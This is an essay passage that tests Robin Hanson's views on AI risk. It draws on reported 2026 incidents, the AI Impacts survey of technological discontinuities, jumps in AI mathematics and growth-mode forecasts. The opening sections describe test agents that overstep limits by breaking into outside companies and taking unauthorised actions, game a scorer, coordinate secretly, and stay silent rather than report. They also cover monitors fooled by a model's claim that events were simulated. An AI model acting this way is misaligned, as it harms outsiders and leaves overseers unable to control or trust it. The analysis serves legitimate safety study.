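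Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the others, which is more than most members of a new organisation would do. Coordinators looked for volunteers that had little of their computing budget left or believed their score was already spoiled. One agent in the second group reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The volunteers therefore often gave up little, but METR also saw no sign of free-riding, which economists would expect in a group this large.

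Evidence of a lasting purpose is weaker. Agents at OpenAI had been leaving each other notes since May. OpenAI erased one message board on 6 July, and by 8 July agents had started others. OpenAI says that the agents behind the new board had trained during the period when the earlier one existed. They may therefore have picked up the habit of looking for other agents during training, without any agent passing a plan on to them.

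However, the projects METR studied were all means of passing a test, and one leading coordinator seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once it no longer seemed useful for that. METR found many attempts to get past automated checks but very little reasoning about how to deceive people. But OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the question of whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on that model.

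### How Hanson's argument held up

Hanson assumed that a system with a narrow task would cause little trouble by trying too hard, but these agents had extremely narrow tasks and attacked an outside company for the sake of a test score. OpenAI traces the first request left for other agents to a training run in May, when an agent that could not reach a protein database file it needed wrote a note asking any agent that found the file to upload it. This weakens the possible defence that hacking belongs with weapons, which Hanson had excepted, because the behaviour did not begin with hacking tests.

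His prediction about the victims also failed. Hugging Face was not relying on the agents that attacked it, and neither were the companies that Claude broke into. The people who relied on OpenAI's products were not directly harmed. The 2023 essay fits these incidents better, because it allowed for harm to outsiders and proposed a remedy.

So far, Hanson has been right that the damage would be limited. Nobody lost control of anything on a global scale, and the losses were the kind companies already suffer from human hackers. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. One would expect this sort of protection in a world of many separate parties, each defending its own property.

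But luck helped. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that some outside process ended them. The attack was already much weaker by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. By contrast, the two victims of Claude that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic itself did not find the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August.

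Monitoring was also harder than Hanson had assumed. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis in six days, and its AI analysts still made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. Anthropic's second search covered roughly 481 million records.

Noticing a failure also did not guarantee that anyone would fix it. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. The company made repairs on 5 and 6 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were in contact again the next day. Hanson's account of learning from failure depends on someone recognising what has failed, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how significant the messages were.

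The response after July was much stronger. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also brought in outside evaluators. METR's team worked on OpenAI's premises, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with access to records and to staff who may share confidential information. The models also show signs of improvement. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer Claude models. The drop is in line with Hanson's expectation that people would correct faults after seeing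 them, though 30 percent is still a high rate.

A lawsuit is now testing his ideas about liability. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking state unfair competition law. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, about the value of METR's AI analysis. Courts may count violations differently, and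 surrendered profits could cost OpenAI far more. No court has ruled yet, so nobody knows whether liability will be large enough to change how developers behave.

In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, also takes a side on whether the attack had a precedent. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blames a company that put growth before safety. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". The two views are compatible, because a court can treat the attackers' developer as it would any other careless company even though the attackers were new.

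### Why many AIs might be as dangerous as one

Hanson's argument also needs AI systems to fail independently of one another. Suppose that a harmful plan succeeds only if *n* monitoring systems all miss it. Each misses it with probability *p*, and there is also a probability *c* that a fault they all share blinds every one of them. The probability that the plan gets through is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *pⁿ*

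If five monitors each miss one plan in ten and share no fault, one plan in 100,000 gets past all of them. If there is also a 1 percent chance of a shared fault that makes all five fail together, about one in 100 gets through. Adding more monitors barely helps, because the shared fault remains. This objection is hard to dismiss because so many AI products now depend on a few base models.

The incidents include examples of such faults. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the danger because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. METR found that its AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. OpenAI replied to the California lawsuit that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. That may help in court, but it undermines the hope that competition will protect customers,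 because they can't switch to a safer supplier if every supplier's models have the fault.

Collusion would be worse, because systems that cooperate can divide the work and cover for each other. Any plan to have AIs watch one another also depends on some of them reporting what they see. METR searched about 1,300 records of agents' activity and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered reporting what was going on, but none of those agents did.

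Hanson had considered a coalition of AIs seizing property from humans in his 2023 essay, and granted that most people might then die. But he argued that human groups could try the same thing today. Working adults, for example, could kill the retired and take their savings. He thought they refrain mainly because they fear legal punishment and social disapproval, and less out of kindness. They must also worry that one seizure would make the next easier, and that they would be its targets. He expected similar pressures to restrain AIs.

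The July attack does not refute this, because Hanson was describing AIs that work for competing owners. The agents in the attack all belonged to one developer, nearly all ran the same model, and they were trying to get past the same scorer. None worked for an owner who stood to lose from the attack and had assigned it to guard against the others. None of these incidents shows AIs with competing owners conspiring against the people they work for. The agents also sometimes showed restraint. When one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for private data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

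But deterrence works only on those with something to lose. An agent whose run is about to end has little reason to fear punishment or a second seizure, and coordinators recruited the agents closest to the end of their runs for sacrifices. The threat has to deter the developer instead, and in July the developer didn't know what its agents were doing. Hanson also relied on revolts being hard to organise, but more than 50 of these agents were working together within hours of the first message.

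It is not yet clear how unusual OpenAI's agents were. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. Anthropic's finding of no coordination covers only its four incidents. It excludes a separate case, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. There is still no evidence on how agents from rival developers behave when one can either report the other's misconduct or join in. Such evidence would bear most directly on Hanson's reply.

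## How often technology jumps: the AI Impacts survey and the same test applied to AI

Hanson's case against foom depends on his claim that technology in general advances mostly in small steps. A single program such as AlphaGo can't prove or disprove such a broad claim. Between 2015 and 2020, the research group AI Impacts collected records of progress in ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies, with some records spanning centuries, and counted the jumps. The group wanted to know how surprised people should be if AI jumped too.

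### Turning a jump into years

The full results are in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group went on expanding until 2020. AI Impacts calls a jump a discontinuity, and sizes it by how many years early the new level arrived compared with the old trend:

jump in years = (progress since the last record / past progress per year) − years since the last record

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a simple example. After superconductivity was discovered in 1911, researchers kept finding materials that worked at higher temperatures, and the record rose by about 0.41 kelvin (K) a year. In 1987 a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen raised the record by about 58 K, to more than 90 K. At the old pace, that increase would have taken 141 years. It came only one year after the previous record, so it was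 a jump of 140 years.

The subtraction stops the method from counting a catch-up after a delay as a jump. If a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress at once, it is back on trend and the jump is zero.

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the past rate, and large if it equals more. Choosing that rate is difficult. Researchers looked at the data before each possible jump, decided whether they resembled a straight line or an exponential curve, and used the average rate over the part that fit. When the earlier data were sparse or erratic, a new point could be far from the trend without meaning much. So AI Impacts calls a jump robust only if a researcher also judged it a clear break from a clear trend.

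### Ten large jumps

The survey covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, and 20 of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) sorts the 63 events behind these jumps into ten that were large and robust, five that were moderate and robust, and 48 that departed from trends too unclear for the departure to be remarkable. AI Impacts' main page combines the last two sets into one of 53. Katja Grace, one of the survey's main authors, gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of the post and 38 at the end. The higher figure is probably right, since the main page's breakdown by type adds up to 38.

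| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
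| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

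Nuclear weapons were the largest jump of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, the American government spent the equivalent of $23 billion on the project, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the bombs were so expensive.

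The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858. Until then, the quickest way to get a message from New York to London was a ship that took more than a week. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, but at that speed a letter of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The cable was therefore a jump of two thousand years of progress when measured by the time to send a short message, but no progress when measured by the time to send a long letter.

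The *Great Eastern*, designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds, lost money for years and sold it to a company that used it to lay cables, including the second transatlantic telegraph cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Even the size of this jump is debatable, because the size of warships had been increasing at an accelerating rate, and if that trend is extended, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

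So a large jump may bring its owner enormous power or only losses. The survey found that jumps were most common in narrow features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Some famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin, for example, caused no clear break in the trend of American syphilis deaths, which were already falling.

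Jumps tended to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. After 1987, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 K a year, 14 times the old rate. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes of pace a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old trend, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to adjust after a surprise.

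The survey's findings on lumpiness fit Hanson's view better. Large robust jumps made up an average of 14 percent of the progress in these trends, and 38 percent in the trends that had at least one. That is much lumpier than his example of locomotives, but most of the progress still came outside these jumps.

### A sample chosen for its jumps

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had a large robust jump. AI Impacts treats that figure as a loose upper limit on the chance that a new technology has one, because it looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped and expected its cases to be heavily skewed towards large jumps. AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions, many of them from questions on Facebook and Quora and from a bounty for good examples, and some from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt shapes. About fifty of the suggestions still awaited a full investigation.

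The bias is mostly in one direction, but the group studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Grace also ended the project thinking jumps were more common than she had expected, partly because the researchers kept finding them where they weren't looking. But nobody can work out a base rate from a sample like this.

In 2020, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate how often technologies jump, using a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's coverage of the history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged whether it had ever made a sudden advance. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the advances big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies. He then guessed that a third of those 12 would survive the kind of scrutiny that AI Impacts applied, leaving 4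 in 50, or 8 percent.

Some evidence supports the guess of a third. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had marked seven of those as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the seven, all large and robust. Three out of seven would imply about 5 in 50, which is close to his figure, though seven cases are very few.

A bigger problem is that Sempere's categories range from the narrow, such as condoms, to the broad, such as robotics. A broad field contains many separate trends, and one of them may jump even if jumps are rare in any given trend. Whether 8 percent is the right starting point for AI therefore depends on whether the question is about AI as a whole or a particular ability. A sudden advance in diagnosing cancer would count as a jump somewhere in AI, but it would worry people much less than a sudden advance in military planning.

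Sempere also thought that the robustness requirement excluded real jumps that were poorly recorded. He was surprised that AI Impacts did not count the fall in book prices after the invention of printing. For AI, he raised his estimate of the chance of a jump to about 30 percent, with perhaps a 2 percent chance each year if a jump is coming at all, and admitted that he had no principled method for the adjustment. Anywhere between 8 and 30 percent, a jump in AI is too likely to dismiss as unheard of, but it should not be the default expectation.

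### Hanson's citation test

In 2018 Hanson had suggested a way to test whether AI is special using academic citations, which he later mentioned to AI Impacts, rather than a history of inventions. He pointed to research showing that dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same curve in most fields. Hanson reasoned that if machine learning advanced in unusually big lumps, its best papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations.

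The curve is roughly lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the citation counts form a bell curve. A wider bell means a lumpier field. The top 1 percent of papers receive about 11 percent of all citations if the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1.1, and about 37 percent if it is 2. That difference would be easy to see in a database of papers.

Hanson predicted that machine learning would look much like other fields, but he only proposed the test and did not run it on recent machine learning papers.

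Even a clear result might not settle much. Hanson himself raised the possibility that scientists cite papers according to their rank within a field, so that the best paper of the year gets the same share of citations whether it is slightly better than the second best or a thousand times better. He thought this unlikely, but it would make every field look alike however lumpy its progress was. Secrecy has since become a second difficulty, because a laboratory that makes a large discovery about training models now has good commercial reasons not to publish it, which would keep the discovery out of the citation data.

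The test also can't detect a threshold that nobody has reached. Before 1945, many separate advances brought physicists closer to a nuclear weapon without producing an explosion, and a citation count from 1944 would have made the field look ordinary. Believers in foom expect self-improving AI to have a similar threshold, so they would take a normal citation curve to mean only that AI hasn't reached it yet.

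### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

The AI Impacts survey included two trends in AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, apart from a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest started the boom in deep learning, was at most a few years ahead of the trend, though the contest had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

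Mathematics in 2026 is a much stronger candidate. To measure AI's effect on the field, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most in any earlier year was four. They included the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

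At most 31 solutions in 34 years is an average of about 0.9 a year. At that rate, 32 solutions would take about 35 years. They took half a year, so AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of more than 34 years, which AI Impacts would call moderate. At the record year's rate, however, 32 solutions would take only eight years, and the jump would be seven and a half years, too small to count in the survey.

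The average is the fairer comparison because the survey uses the average pace of the established trend, and one exceptional year is not a trend. The superconductor record is just as sensitive to this choice. Measured against the later pace of 5.7 K a year, the 1987 jump equals nine years of progress. Even at the record pace of four solutions a year, one would expect two in six months, so the 32 that appeared were still a break from the trend.

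Older data also put the jump in the moderate range. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia to estimate that a notable conjecture has a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, a list of 100 open problems would take about 56 years to shrink to 68. The estimate has its own biases, since people remember some conjectures because they stayed open for so long.

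A different list of problems shows no jump. Thomas Bloom's website collects hundreds of questions, many of them obscure, left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the status of 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, or about 67 a year. Willems has since recorded another 224 resolved problems, up to September 2026, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*. At the earlier pace, these would have taken 3.4 years, so the jump can't be larger than that, whenever the count began.

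The estimate of the earlier pace is probably too high, because some of those 111 changes recorded solutions that mathematicians had found years before. The count also ends before the largest batch of AI results came out. Still, the contrast resembles that of the telegraph, which was a great leap for short messages and useless for long ones. Solutions to famous problems had been rare, so a burst of them amounted to decades of progress at the earlier pace, while Erdős problems were already being solved so often that a larger number of solutions amounted to far fewer years.

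The way developers publish results can also make a count look more abrupt than the work behind it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that its agents had done the work in a matter of weeks. Releasing the papers together would produce a spike in a graph of solutions per day but would have little effect on a graph of solutions per six months. The total also depends on what counts as a solution. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI classes 63 percent of the results as full solutions and another 27 percent as special cases.

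Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 percent, were counterexamples, so AI was not mainly solving problems where a computer can disprove a general statement by finding a single exception. In djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the results by AI and about a quarter of those by human mathematicians over the past decade.

A better reason for caution is that mathematicians are trying to do more than solve problems. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in the subject, warned in an open letter that AI companies risked closing off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. AI Impacts separates measures of performance from measures of overall value for the same reason. The jump might be smaller on a measure of mathematical understanding, if anyone could construct one.

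### The smoother trends

Solutions to famous problems jumped, but broader measures of AI followed fairly steady curves. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can do by how long a skilled person would need for them. In March 2025 it reported that the length of software tasks agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency reported in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, is also a fast trend that doesn't require a single great leap. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, so the wave of mathematical solutions came while chip sales, measured by computing power, were growing more slowly than before.

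General ability is harder to track because most tests are useful only for a short time. Early models score near zero on a hard test, and later ones get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues used models with scores on several tests to place all the tests on one scale. On Epoch AI's index, which uses the same approach, the best models have improved steadily except for one change of pace. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that scores had been rising almost twice as fast since spring 2024 as in the two years before that. Grace noticed the same pattern in other technologies, where the more basic event was often a new rate of progress.

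According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this could be another way to follow and pace AI progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text, and it falls as the pretraining loss falls. Unlike a test, it has no top score for models to reach. But it leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining, and that later training is what set o1 apart from GPT-4o.

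These curves are weak evidence that AI in general has not jumped, because AI Impacts' test is very hard to pass in a field that moves this fast. The test measures jumps in years of past progress, and a year of past progress in AI is already enormous. The table shows how much each measure would have to rise at once, beyond its normal growth, to register a jump of only ten years.

| Measure | Normal growth | Sudden rise needed for a ten-year jump |
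|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold a year | About 9,500-fold |
| Length of task | Doubles every seven months | About 145,000-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Sixfold a year | About 60 million-fold |

To make a ten-year jump, agents that could manage one-hour tasks would have to progress overnight to tasks that take a person about 70 years of full-time work. A sudden hundredfold rise, from one hour to two and a half working weeks, would change many people's jobs, but the survey would count it as a jump of less than four years. For superconductors, a rise of 4.1 K was enough for a ten-year jump.

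The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weak evidence about how much time people will have to react. Writing laws, testing systems and retraining workers all take time, and a steep trend doesn't speed them up. A smooth curve that doubles every seven months can be more disruptive than a large jump in a field where progress is slow. The curve may also look smooth only to the people who plot it. The Aztecs could not follow the gradual improvement of European ships, so for them the change was sudden.

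### How steady progress produces sudden results

The survey's example of Atlantic crossing speeds best explains how smooth trends and the jump in mathematics can both occur. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could reach about 30 miles an hour, a speed that record-holding ocean liners didn't average until 1909. If the plane had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes gained speed and range together over the next 16 years, but the added speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until 1919, when a plane finally had the range to cross. It did so at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

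The first intercontinental missile did the same thing in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The record average speed for a plane making the crossing was 288 knots. However gradually rockets improved, the first one to cross was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

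Open problems in mathematics have this kind of threshold because a problem stays on the list only as long as every human who tries it fails. An AI that improves from a schoolchild's level to a good professor's may solve thousands of exercises along the way but almost no famous open problems. Once it passes the best specialists, many of those problems come within reach at about the same time. Results on easier tests did give warning. As djbinder recalls, people were mocking leading models a few years ago for failing to multiply numbers, and by mid-2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

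Long chains of reasoning make the threshold sharper. Suppose that a proof takes 200 steps, that a single mistake ruins it, and that an AI makes a mistake in a fraction *e* of its steps. Its chance of finishing is

(1 − *e*)²⁰⁰

If the error rate halves every year, from 8 percent to 4, 2, 1 and then 0.5 percent, the chance of success rises from practically zero to 0.03, 1.8, 13 and then 37 percent. Someone who counted only finished proofs would see almost none for two years and then a rapid increase, even though the error rate fell by the same proportion each year. Real systems can check their work and fix mistakes, which changes the numbers but not the general pattern.

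The model can also be copied, so a skill that would have taken decades to spread through the profession was applied to every problem at once. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The average solution took the equivalent of three hours of its publicly available service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

Sudden results don't require a lumpy innovation in Hanson's sense. Many small improvements in chips, algorithms and training could add up to a steady rise in ability, and the results would still come suddenly on tasks that require a minimum level of ability. This makes his evidence on small innovations less reassuring, because AI affects people through its results rather than its inputs.

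The jump in mathematics also gives little support to foom, which needs one system to leave its rivals behind. The jump was sudden, but at least two competing companies made it. OpenAI published its 372 results in early October, and Anthropic's models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis about six weeks later. A threshold in AI research itself would favour Yudkowsky. Developers could watch for one by tracking how much of their own research AI can do unaided before it can do all of it, much as Grace suggests one could have watched the rockets.

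## Forecasts drawn from history and how they have fared

Hanson has used history to criticise other people's forecasts and to make his own, including two of when AI will transform the economy. One is based on two million years of economic growth and the other on AI researchers' recollections of their previous twenty years. The two predicted dates fall in different centuries.

### From foraging to industry and beyond

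In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output since two million BC. His preferred curve has three growth modes, long periods when output doubles at a steady rate. For the era before humans, he used the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
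|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140-fold |

To forecast the next mode, he assumed that it would speed growth up about as much as one of the earlier ones had:

next doubling time = present doubling time / speed-up

Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups gives 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The 6.3 years is shorter than the economy's actual doubling time of 15 years because this curve places the present in the middle of a slow change from farming to industry. A simpler curve adds the modes together. In it, farming output doubles every 860 years and industrial output every 15, but the curve requires an extra mode between them, with a doubling time of 58 years, that Hanson found hard to interpret. With that curve, the next doubling time could be anything from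 two and a half weeks to four years.

By 2023 Hanson's forecast was looser. In *AI Risk, Again*, he expected the economy to shift over roughly a decade to doubling every few months or faster, most likely because AI would come to dominate it. He based this doubling time partly on the fact that a fully automated factory already has a doubling time of a few months.

The decade can be checked against the earlier transitions. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson dates the speed-up in growth towards farming to about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, and the one towards industry to 1600 to 1900. The first took about 42 percent of a foraging doubling time and the second about 33 percent of a farming one. The same fractions of 15 years are five or six years, somewhat less than a decade. The decade matters to Hanson because he thinks it is plenty of time for ordinary testing to catch AI systems that don't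 do what their owners want.

Nobody can score the main forecast yet, but parts of it have been checked against some data. In one test, Hanson fitted both curves to figures that ended in 1900. The simpler curve predicted that the economy would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and the actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred curve predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of the industrial mode in 2060 rather than 2020. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates more reliably than timing.

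The preferred curve has not done well since, either. On that curve, the old and new modes should have contributed equally in 2020, with growth at about half the full industrial rate and a doubling time of about 12.6 years. In 2023 Hanson still gave the doubling time as 15 years, and he thought progress was slowing worldwide.

His forecast dates have changed too. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he wrote that the economy might change modes "within the next 50 years or so". He extended this to the next century in the 2000 paper and to the next few centuries in the 2023 post, so the window widened by much more than the 25 years that had passed. The 2000 paper's calculations show why he had little basis for a firm date. If the industrial economy had to grow as much as the foraging or farming economy did before the next mode began, that mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996.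 Counting each mode's growth differently gave 2067 and 2075, and comparisons with animal brains gave 2072 or 2120.

### Five percent in twenty years

Hanson's other forecast came from asking AI researchers about past progress. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he returned to a conference on uncertainty in AI. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Judges rated 27 percent of the sentences true, and 8 percent both relevant and worth saying. According to *AI Progress Estimate*, he then asked a few researchers with twenty years' experience what share of the distance from its starting point to human ability their field had covered in that time. They roughly agreed with his guess of 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration.

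If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, then

years remaining = 20 × (1 − *f*) / *f*

At 10 percent that is 180 years, and at 5 percent it is 380. In 2012 Hanson wrote only that there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries. In his later book *The Age of Em*, he estimated that half of these fields would take about two to four centuries to reach human level, including the 20 years already past, and that a broadly capable AI would probably take longer. In 2017 he still estimated that advanced AI was several centuries away.

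Hanson kept adding answers until 2017, and they varied far more than the first few. A specialist in explanations that humans can understand said less than 0.5 percent, which implies about 4,000 more years. Two experts in constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that obey a set of rules) said their field had passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson asked about each field as people had defined it at the start, because researchers might otherwise redefine it around whatever had worked.

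The result still depends heavily on who answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to Hanson's full set of answers and got 372 years. A larger 2016 survey of AI experts gave 36 years, but 142 years among those who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield, as Hanson's method requires. In that survey, 67 percent said that progress was accelerating, which a straight line can't allow for. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already suggested that Hanson's small sample might have happened to include people from slow subfields, or researchers who are hard to impress.

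The straight-line extrapolation also leaves unclear what happens to computing power per dollar, which grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years these researchers were describing. Continuing at "the same pace" for another 372 years could mean the same growth in computing, which would multiply it by more than 10^50. If it means no more growth, the past pace is no guide to future progress.

Language is the clearest test of these forecasts. In 2013 Claire Cardie told Hanson that natural language processing had come 20 percent of the way in two decades, which implies another 80 years at the same pace. In 2016 Henry Kautz said 10 percent, though he had noticed an acceleration in the previous five years. ChatGPT came out in 2022, and by late 2026 language models were proving famous mathematical conjectures. The estimates for robotics were as low or lower, and no comparable advance has overturned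 them. Hanson's forecast could also still come true, because it is about machines doing most jobs more cheaply than people, which has not happened. But he assumed that progress would continue at a steady pace, and this proved wrong for language within ten years.

He acknowledged the method's weak point in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, seven months after GPT-2's release. He defended the method by saying that people who have worked on hard problems for twenty years know what remains unsolved. But he added that past experience would stop being relevant if the regime changed, meaning the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives. He saw no sign that it had.

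The two forecasts also give different dates for roughly the same event, since Hanson thinks AI is the most likely cause of the next growth mode. Most of the growth-mode dates fall between 2032 and 2120, while the straight line from 2012 gives 2192 to 2392.

### What allows the inference?

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks AI may well kill everyone, asked what rule permits conclusions like these. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), he supposes that someone accidentally drops a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York and asks whether this would cause human extinction. A forecaster could object that one economic era has always taken a long time to replace another, whereas the bomb would transform the economy in minutes. Shapira argues that everyone can see this objection is irrelevant only because they have already worked out what a bomb does. The trend is therefore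 considered only after the causal reasoning is finished, and counts only if it agrees with the result.

He accepts the outside view as a correction for a known bias, such as when people always underestimate how long a project will take. But he rejects the general idea that the future must resemble the past. He thinks science advances by finding mechanisms that explain many observations, and that the date of an observation is no reason to trust or distrust a mechanism.

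Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira had called his historical rates arbitrary but appealed only to uncertainty, without offering another basis for estimating rates. This criticism is fair. Shapira answered that simple algorithms for very effective planning probably exist, and asked why the path to the first one should be long. This might be a good reason to expect such an algorithm eventually, but it doesn't provide a rate either, and the dispute was about how fast things would go.

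Another common objection is that three transitions are too few to predict a fourth. This is a bigger problem for predicting when the next transition will come than for predicting how fast growth will be after it. The three speed-ups in the preferred curve amount to 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 halvings of the doubling time. If they are random draws from one bell curve, the standard 95 percent range for a fourth is surprisingly narrow, at about 5.6 to 9.4 halvings, or a doubling time between half a week and seven weeks. The same calculation for how much each mode grew before the next one took over (16, 8.9 and 7.6 doublings) gives a range from less than zero to 33 doublings, so the next transition could be long overdue or centuries away.

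The narrow range for speed depends on the choice of curve, since the simpler curve gave anything up to four years, and on very little data. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson had two population figures, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. These alone imply a doubling time of about 220,000 years, almost exactly his result for foraging. A contributor to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had written a mathematical paper on the subject, thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than an informal argument.

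A curve that fits past population well can still give a bad forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula in *Science* that fitted the past very well but had the number of humans becoming infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

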